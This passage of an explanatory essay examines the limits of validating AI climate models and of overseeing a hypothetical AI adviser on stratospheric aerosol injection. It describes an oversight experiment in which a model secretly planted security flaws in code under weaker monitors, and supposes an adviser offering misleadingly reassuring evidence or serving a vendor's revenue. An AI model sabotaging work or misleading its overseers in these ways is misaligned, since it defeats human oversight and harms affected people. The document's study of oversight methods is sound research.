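Disagreement between the AI models roughly doubled in the warmer climate, correctly indicating that they were outside their range. One model may account for much of the increase, since the estimate fell as low as 0.78 when the researchers resampled the data and left out one model at a time.

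The low figure for 1979–2014 offers limited reassurance. The AI models probably agreed because they had all learned from ERA5, so they could also share its errors. Comparing models catches only mistakes that some of them don't make, so it works better when the models are independent. Landsberg and colleagues also found that the AI simulations varied too little. The hottest 1% of months in the AI models were more than 1 °C cooler than those in the physics-based models. A planner who relied on the spread of the AI simulations would prepare for too narrow a range of climates.

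### Michalak and Platt on missing benchmarks

Michalak and Platt (2026), in *The Algorithmic Planet*, argue that problems like these limit where AI can help with climate change. Michalak studies the carbon cycle at the Carnegie Institution for Science, and Platt leads applied science at Google Research. They call a problem tractable for AI if it is well defined, has plenty of data and offers a clear benchmark, a standard against which to score a model. Their five cases run roughly from most to least tractable:

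| Use of AI | What developers can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing an electricity grid | Forecasts against metered supply and demand | Very little |
| Disaster warning and relief | Warnings against past floods and fires | How the same disaster would have gone with another relief plan |
| Helping aircraft avoid contrails | Whether a contrail formed | How much warming it caused |
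| Measuring greenhouse gas flows | Readings from about 1,000 towers, each covering roughly a square kilometre | Flows across most of the world |
| Projecting climate over decades | A short record of past climate | The future climate |

A system that predicts contrails and the warming they cause can be only partly checked against observations. Contrails are the trails of ice cloud behind aircraft, and some of them trap heat for hours. Only about 5% of flight distance produces lasting contrails, and 15% of those cause 80% of the warming, so small changes to a few flights could prevent much of it. Satellite images show where contrails form, which gives developers many examples with known answers. But nobody can observe the same sky without the aircraft, so researchers must estimate the warming with physical models that are very uncertain. With reliable estimates, airlines might need to divert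 only half as many flights.

Michalak and Platt see problems with using almost every part of the observational record for long-term projections. Detailed satellite observations cover only a few decades. The measurements are often at the wrong scale for the models, the most important quantities are often the hardest to monitor, and the errors can be too large to show which model is better. Ice cores and tree rings reach further back, but researchers need models to convert them into temperatures.

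The climate itself adds to the difficulty. Greenhouse gases are changing the relationships that a model learns from past data, and natural variation makes their effect hard to isolate. There may also be tipping points, at which a little more warming causes an abrupt and perhaps irreversible change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. If such a change has never happened, the training data contain no example of it. Michalak and Platt warn that if a simulation does produce an unprecedented change, it is hard to distinguish from a numerical error or a programming bug.

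Michalak and Platt are optimistic despite this. They imagine that by 2036 AI systems will write climate models, using software that searches for code that scores better on a chosen measure. This would suit the grid and contrail detection. For the climate of 2080, the search would have to score models on the past climate, and Henn and colleagues' results show that models with similar scores on the past can differ greatly in a warmer world. Michalak and Platt also want AI-written models to obey physical laws, and scientists to vet a shared model to build on. Both would help, but neither provides the missing benchmark. They also call for better observations, which would let researchers reject more of the bad models.

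### Physics-based models have much the same problem

Michalak and Platt also give a reason not to simply trust the older, physics-based models. These contain millions of lines of code and hundreds of parameterizations, which interact in ways that even experts do not fully understand. Nobody can check the models' projections for 2080 yet either. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) reports that they struggle with clouds and fail to reproduce some observed patterns of surface warming and rainfall.

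Landsberg and colleagues' figures support the reply. The average temperatures of their five physics-based models ranged from 0.86 °C too low to 2.82 °C too high, while the AI models stayed within half a degree in the training years. The physics-based models also varied more than ERA5 and the AI models varied less, but the physics-based models were further off.

Neither physics-based nor learned climate models can be checked against a benchmark for the future, but they do not extrapolate equally well. The laws of motion and the conservation of energy will be the same in 2080, so scientists have good reason to trust the parts of a model that follow from them. They have less reason to trust a formula for clouds fitted to today's weather, whether a person or a neural network did the fitting. The more a projection depends on such fitted relationships, the less reason there is to trust it. In a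 fully learned model nearly all of the projection depends on them, and in a hybrid like NeuralGCM somewhat less does.

Researchers judge learned models in warmer climates mainly by comparing them with physics-based models. This comparison correctly identifies an error when ACE2 cools the land, because the physics of land warming is well understood. But if learned models became better than physics-based ones at predicting how clouds respond, the improvement would look like an error.

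### Missing labels and faulty ones

In both learned climate modeling and weak-to-strong training, developers can supervise a model over only part of the range in which people will use it, and they have to hope that what it learned still holds in the rest. More than one rule may fit the data in the supervised part, and which one the model learned becomes important only outside it, where developers can't check. ACE2-SOM, for example, could fit its data without separating the effects of carbon dioxide from those of ocean warmth, much as a model can fit an evaluator's labels by imitating the evaluator.

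Unlike the student in weak-to-strong training, a climate model learns from observations and physics-based simulations, not from the judgements of a less capable teacher. These data contain errors. ERA5, for example, understates the peak winds of cyclones, and so do models trained on it. But there is no teacher's score from which to calculate PGR. Methods that let a student overrule doubtful labels would help little with projections for 2080, because no labels exist for that year.

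The remedies differ too. Clark and colleagues could create the missing examples because physicists know enough about air and heat to simulate conditions that have never occurred, but nobody can simulate voters' responses to a thirty-year carbon tax in the same way.

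## An AI adviser on stratospheric aerosol injection, worked through

The weaknesses of climate projections matter most when people use them to decide how to change the climate. In stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), aircraft would release particles, or a gas such as sulphur dioxide that forms them, about 20 km up. The particles would reflect a little sunlight back into space and cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do for a year or two. Whoever ran the programme would have to decide every year how much to inject, and might ask an AI system for advice.

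### The proposal and its state in 2026

SAI would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. The particles fall out after 12 to 18 months, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as people wanted the cooling. If injections stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming the particles had masked would return rapidly. Climate scientists call this the termination effect, and it grows with the amount of warming masked.

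Nobody knows how much cooling a tonne of sulphur would produce. Gruener, who heads the research organization Reflective, writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that today's models disagree by roughly a factor of two, and that about 40% of the disagreement comes from how particles form and grow. Larger particles reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner, so each tonne cools less as the particles grow. A curve fitted to one climate model's output in *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) implies that a tonne produces about 30% less haze when the yearly injection is 10 million tonnes than when it is 2 million. The effects on regional rainfall and the ozone layer are even less certain.

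No one has deployed SAI on a scale that could cool the planet. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the American start-up Make Sunsets has released about 0.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide from balloons. In Britain, the government-sponsored funding body ARIA will support five small outdoor experiments, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from Parliament's science office, POST. In October 2026, students from two German universities flew a balloon experiment from northern Sweden to study how chalk dust changes sunlight in the stratosphere (*Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen*, 2026).

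### Adjusting the dose once a year

Computer simulations of SAI already contain an automatic adviser of a simple kind. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, use simulations in which injection starts in 2035 and a feedback algorithm changes the amount every year to keep the global temperature on target. The target falls from about 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels to 1.0 °C over the first ten years. A basic controller of this type follows a rule such as

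next year's injection = planned amount + k₁ × latest gap + k₂ × sum of past gaps

where a gap is the measured temperature minus the target, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the plan is 8 million tonnes, last year was 0.1 °C too warm, the gaps so far add up to 0.3 °C, and both constants are 4 million tonnes per degree. The rule then gives 8 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 9.6 million tonnes. Because of the last term, a small error that persists eventually changes the dose a great deal.

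More elaborate versions inject at several latitudes to hold steady the global temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. In all versions, people set the targets. All versions also work from a simulated planet whose temperature is known exactly, whereas *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) suggests that a real programme could use satellite measurements of temperature and haze.

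Researchers have proposed giving this job to AI. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, describe an agent that would choose one of ten doses for each of 73 bands of latitude every year, which makes 10^73 possible combinations. The climate model they chose needs about 15 hours to simulate one year, so they planned to train the agent on a fast neural-network imitation and check its choices in the full model afterwards. Their suggested reward is

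reward = −(largest value, over all places, of w_P × rainfall change + w_T × temperature change)

where both changes count as departures from the pre-industrial climate in either direction, and w_P and w_T are weights that the designers choose. Each training run would last ten simulated years. The agent would therefore pay no penalty for anything that happened in year eleven, including a sudden stop.

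That paper was a proposal with preliminary simulations. Since then, researchers have mainly used machine learning to analyse simulated SAI, such as by adding local detail to rainfall projections (*Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations* (2026)). No large-scale injection is under way for an AI system to control, so the adviser in the example below is hypothetical. It would also have to outperform the simple rule above, which anyone can check with a calculator.

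### How long a change takes to show

Evaluators could check the adviser's recommendations against the climate only once the effects stood out from ordinary variation. Let s be the standard deviation of a yearly mean, d the shift they are looking for and r the correlation between one year and the next. If years were independent, the average of n years would have a standard error of s/√n. But warm years tend to follow warm years, so each new year adds less information, and the squared error grows by a factor of about (1 + r)/(1 − r). Setting d equal to two standard errors gives

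n ≈ (2s/d)² × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

The inputs in this table are illustrative:

| Quantity | Variability (s) | Shift (d) | Correlation (r) | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.5 | 12 |
| Temperature of one region | 0.5 °C | 0.1 °C | 0 | 100 |
| Summer rain in one region | 10% | 3% | 0 | 44 |

Halving the shift quadruples the wait. The formula also assumes that evaluators know exactly what the climate would have been without the change. If they had to estimate that from an equally long earlier period, the waits would double. Even after the stated number of years, a real shift of size d would fall short of the two-error threshold about half the time.

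Published estimates use better statistics and spatial patterns, but the waits are similar. Lo, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Best scale for detecting the effects of stratospheric sulphate aerosol geoengineering*, used one climate model in place of the real world and tested how soon fingerprints from other models would detect the cooling from 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, studied the harder question of when a planet held at 1.5 °C by SAI would look different from one held there by lower greenhouse gas levels. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded natural variability.

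Petchetti and Visioni trained a simple classifier to tell which of five injection strategies had produced a year's climate, when all five held global temperature at the same level. They contrast their result with two easier tasks. Labe and colleagues tried to detect whether SAI was happening, and Dong and colleagues tried to identify which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated actor was using.

| What observers try to detect | Time after the start | Source |
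|---|---|---|
| Latitude of an uncoordinated injection | About 2 years | Dong and colleagues |
| Whether SAI is happening | About 5 years | Labe and colleagues |
| Cooling of the global average | Within 10 years in most comparisons | Lo and colleagues |
| Which of five coordinated strategies is in use | 8–14 years | Petchetti and Visioni |
| Difference in global rainfall | 11 years | MacMartin and colleagues |
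| Differences in many individual regions | Not by 2100 | MacMartin and colleagues |

These times come from simulations, and Petchetti and Visioni used only one climate model, with three runs of each strategy. Changing one setting of their classifier moved the date by up to about six years. More importantly for the adviser, every row covers a whole programme. The effect of one year's increase is much smaller and would take longer to detect.

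### One recommendation under five methods

For ten years, a hypothetical programme has kept the planet 0.2 °C cooler than it would otherwise have been. Last year was 0.1 °C warmer than the target, and the AI adviser recommends raising next year's injection enough to cool the planet by another 0.1 °C. Given the variability in the first row of the earlier table, about one year in six would be at least 0.1 °C above the target by chance.

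Suppose also that the increase would do harm that nobody has noticed. Each 0.1 °C of cooling reduces one monsoon region's summer rain by about 1%, and that rain normally varies by 10% from year to year. The increase would raise the region's loss from 2% to 3%. These numbers are invented, although Petchetti and Visioni cite evidence that many effects of SAI grow roughly in proportion to the cooling.

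| Method | What the evaluator sees | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Many proposed doses, which officials label good or bad | The model already understands the rainfall effect, and the officials' errors are hard to imitate |
| Debate | The recommendation, an opponent's objections and the replies | The opponent knows of the effect, and the dispute ends in something the judge can check |
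| Simulated consequences | Simulated climates with and without the increase | The simulator ranks the two choices correctly, region by region |
| Stepwise approval | One year's increase, before its effects | The evaluator can foresee where a series of increases leads |
| Forecast checks | The adviser's probabilities, any contradictions between them, and its record so far | Skill over one year carries over to decades |

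Weak-to-strong training is easier to test here than it was for a carbon tax. Developers could use a physics-based climate model in place of the real world, simulate each dose's effects, and calculate how much of the performance gap the student recovers. But as with any perfect-model test, a high score would not show where the climate model itself is wrong about monsoons. The labels are also a problem, because officials would probably call a dose good if it kept the global temperature near the target, and a student could easily imitate that rule. The programme deliberately holds global temperature steady, so little can be learned from it about side effects. When Petchetti and Visioni gave their classifier only global temperature, its results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

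In a debate, the opponent could point out that last year's warmth came from an El Niño and will pass. The judge can look this up, and it might be enough to stop an unnecessary increase. If the opponent then raised the monsoon, the adviser could reply that ten years of records show no significant loss of rain. This would probably be true even if rainfall had dropped by 2%, because a test on ten years of data would miss a loss of that size about nine times in ten. A judge who took the reply as evidence of safety would approve the increase. A good opponent would explain how weak the test is, and the judge could check the arithmetic but would still not know whether the rain was declining.

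Simulated consequences would let the evaluator compare the rainfall directly, if the simulator represents the effect. A learned simulator may not even represent the injection. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduces a training dataset that includes SAI, and adds a measure of stratospheric haze because the four standard inputs did not capture the particles' effect on sunlight. A simulator without that input would produce the same future for both doses. One that had the input but got the monsoon wrong would be more dangerous, because the evaluator would see a slightly cooler planet with no drawbacks and approve.

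Under stepwise approval, each increase looks small. After ten of them, the region would have lost 10% of its rain, and the planet would depend on particles masking 1 °C of warming. By then the harm would be large enough to detect in about four years of data, but ending the programme quickly would bring back the full 1 °C. MONA would not prevent this, because the dependence, like the harm in the river valley, can build up even if the adviser has no incentive to create it. Evaluators could reduce the risk by judging each request together with the total warming masked so far.

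Forecast checks would give the fastest feedback. The adviser might give a 70% chance that next year's global temperature will be within 0.1 °C of the target, and evaluators could score that forecast a year later. Doing well for a decade would show skill at predicting El Niño and the planet's response to a known dose, neither of which requires understanding the monsoon. Each year, the adviser could also give a 5% chance of serious rainfall loss without contradicting itself. Using global temperature as a proxy outcome would repeat the mistake of the heart drug trial, because the particles can affect rainfall in ways that don't show up in global temperature.

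### Caution that adjusts to observed losses

Most of these methods train or judge an adviser before it acts. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) proposes Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), a method for supervising a system while it is in use. CCO makes an AI agent more cautious after something goes wrong and less cautious while things go well.

At each decision, the agent gives every possible action a a usefulness score, U(a). A designated default action, a₀, is always available, and the method assumes that it causes no loss. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score the actions too. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default:

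Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

where q_i is the score from overseer i. CCO picks the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Δ(a)

so a larger λ means more caution. It then observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1, and updates the caution level:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

α is the loss rate people are willing to accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a full loss raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless decision lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless decisions therefore cancel one full loss, so the average loss settles near 0.05. If λ goes high enough, the system always chooses the default.

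Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, at low, medium and high effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the high-effort solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, and the low-effort solution was the default.

| Choice of solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
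|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO with a 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the high-effort solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The loss rates stayed close to their targets or below them, which is impressive given that the overseers were weaker than the agent and did not know which flaws to look for. But holding losses to a 5% target meant that CCO solved barely more tasks than the default did. The experiment also favoured the controller, which learned immediately after each choice whether the solution contained a flaw.

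A climate programme would get that information late. Overman and Bayati prove that if every loss becomes known within D decisions, the average loss after n decisions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is a level at which the system always chooses the default. Suppose it starts at λ̄, the target is 5% and D is 12. After 300 programming tasks, the limit is 0.05 + 13/300, or about 9%. After 30 yearly decisions on injection, it is 0.05 + 13/30, or 48%. Getting the limit down to 10% would take 260 years. With the 44-year delay for the monsoon, the limit after 30 years exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. More initial caution would tighten the limit, but only because the system would choose the default for longer.

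Even this calculation assumes that each loss eventually becomes known and can be traced to a particular decision, but twelve years of temperatures would reveal only the combined effect of twelve doses. If evaluators recorded "no harm detected" as a loss of zero, CCO would count every undetectable harm as a success and become less cautious. The proof for noisy feedback covers errors that average out, but a monitoring system that consistently misses small losses of rain makes errors in one direction.

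CCO also handles rare disasters poorly. One catastrophe in 50 yearly decisions is an average loss of 2%, which is within a 5% target. Because no single loss can exceed 1, a ruined harvest and the collapse of an ice sheet could count the same. CCO becomes more cautious only after a loss, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

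A harmless default may be the hardest condition to meet. Before a programme begins, the natural default is not to inject. Ten years into the programme, stopping abruptly would cause rapid warming, while holding the dose steady would continue any harm it was already doing and let the planet warm as greenhouse gases rose. Suppose the default causes harm of 0.1 a year and the target is 0.05. Then λ rises every year that the system chooses the default, and CCO becomes increasingly biased towards a harmful action. The method would be more useful for the daily running of a programme, such as routing aircraft, where decisions are frequent, mistakes appear within days and keeping a plane on the ground is safe.

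### Gates, small steps and stopping rules

CCO reacts to losses, whereas a staged plan demands evidence before each increase in scale. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* borrows this approach from clinical trials:

| Phase | Purpose | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learn what models, laboratories and existing observations can show | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| 1 | Measure how particles form and grow, using small releases | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
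| 2 | Measure how winds spread the particles around the globe | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion |
| 3 | Begin cooling slowly and compare the effects with predictions | Ongoing | Not yet estimated |

Together, the first three phases would take 10 to 22 years. Phase 1 would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total, far too little to affect the climate at the surface. Gates separate the later phases. The programme passes a gate only if the evidence has narrowed the projections, SAI would reduce climate risks in at least one scenario, and the next phase would address uncertainties that still matter, with systems in place to run it responsibly. Otherwise the work is repeated or the programme ends. Gruener wants independent parties to set the criteria in advance, and says Reflective will not judge whether the programme has met them.

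This fits an irreversible decision better than CCO does, because nothing has to go wrong before caution takes effect. An AI adviser could help assemble the evidence for a gate without a say in whether it opens. But the early phases mainly address uncertainty about the cooling per tonne. Reflective expects that uncertainty to shrink by about a quarter after Phase 1 and two-thirds after Phase 2. The effect of a sustained haze on a monsoon would remain a projection until Phase 3, when the experiment is also the deployment.

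In Phase 3, larger steps can be confirmed sooner but require a larger commitment before each check. With the illustrative figures for global temperature, a step of 0.1 °C takes 12 years to confirm, so reaching 1 °C of cooling would take 120 years if each step were confirmed before the next. Steps of 0.2 °C take three years each and would get there in 15. The simulated programme of Petchetti and Visioni lowers its target by about 0.05 °C a year, much faster than anyone could confirm the individual steps. Regional harm takes even longer to detect. In the monsoon example, a step of 0.2 °C reduces rainfall by 2%, which would take a century to detect, so no practical schedule could wait for that evidence.

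A stopping rule could rely on weaker evidence, for instance by pausing the programme if any region's rainfall fell one standard error below expectations. Each region would then have about a one-in-six chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent regions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%, and people would soon ignore the rule or argue about exceptions to it. The rule also has to define stopping. Early in a programme, an immediate halt does little harm. Once the particles mask a full degree of warming, stopping safely requires reducing the dose over many years, and any harm from the particles continues during that time. Evaluators can therefore tolerate false alarms only near the beginning, when they have the least data.

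### Whose climate, and whose decision

Oversight can help people find out whether last year was an El Niño year, how much sulphur the aircraft released and whether a simulation ran correctly. It can also improve rainfall forecasts, or at least expose overconfident ones. But even correct forecasts for every region would not determine which climate the adviser should aim for.

The reward that Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggest contains several answers to that question. It treats the pre-industrial climate as ideal, although people in some cold countries may prefer a warmer one. Its weights decide how many degrees are worth how much rain. It also judges a plan by the worst-affected place, whether that place is a city or an empty desert. The authors note that designers could take population into account, and doing so can reverse the result. In this invented example, higher numbers mean a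 greater departure from the desired climate:

| | North (10% of people) | South (90% of people) | Worst place | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Plan 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.61 |

An adviser that protects the worst-affected place recommends Plan 2, and one that minimizes the average recommends Plan 1, even if both have perfect forecasts. Training on evaluators' preferences would only move the choice to whoever picked the evaluators.

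Even if people agreed about the science, they might not agree on who should decide. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over SAI. None of the three groups agreed on how to govern it. Rivalry and sovereignty shaped the talks more than the climate did, participants often overlooked the scientific representatives, and countries that could not check evidence for themselves were at a disadvantage. ARIA's programme director concludes that "evidence alone will not resolve political disagreement" but that decisions without independent evidence would be worse. An AI adviser owned by one government would probably make that disadvantage worse, since the others would have to trust advice they could not examine.

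It is also unclear whether anyone would wait for an agreement. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold thought that a wealthy country could start SAI alone and disrupt the Indian monsoon as a side effect. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. But Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. According to Mathur, the European Union has opened a €35 million tender for research on detecting such interventions and tracing their origin.

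### Should the work go ahead?

Few public bodies support deployment today. Mathur reports that in a September 2026 assessment, the UN Environment Programme found that current evidence does not support reflecting sunlight as a viable response to climate change. The British government opposes deployment but funds research on the risks. POST's contributors thought SAI could never be a stand-alone solution, though research suggests that some forms, alongside other policies, might reduce climate risk globally while increasing it in some regions. E&E News' *UK science academy sees promise in solar geoengineering* reports that the Royal Society reviewed the field in 2025 but made no recommendation on whether governments should allow outdoor experiments.

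The case for researching SAI is that warming may become severe enough for some government to try it, with or without good evidence. Gruener argues that SAI may be one of the few ways to lower temperatures within decades, and that research would also succeed if it showed that SAI is a bad idea. A country that never intends to use SAI might still want to know how another country's programme would affect it.

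Critics worry that research weakens the pressure to cut emissions and builds momentum towards deployment that is hard to stop. The evidence on momentum is mixed. POST notes that public opposition or conflicts of interest have ended some outdoor projects, but also that commercial and philanthropic sources provided over $60 million in 2025 alone, compared with about $340 million from all sources since 2007. Because regional harm is hard to detect, even a careful programme could hurt people for decades without anyone being able to prove it. This strengthens the critics' case against deployment. It is a weaker argument against small outdoor studies, which could not do such harm but also cannot settle the regional questions.

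Private development adds a conflict of interest that would affect any AI adviser. The Israeli-American company Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). One of its founders told Politico that the world needs a safe and controlled option, while the Center for International Environmental Law calls the technology "inherently unpredictable". Stardust is also developing systems to disperse and monitor the particles. If one company sold the particles, measured their effects and trained the adviser, a recommendation to inject more would raise its revenue. Evaluators would also depend on the company's data to check that recommendation.
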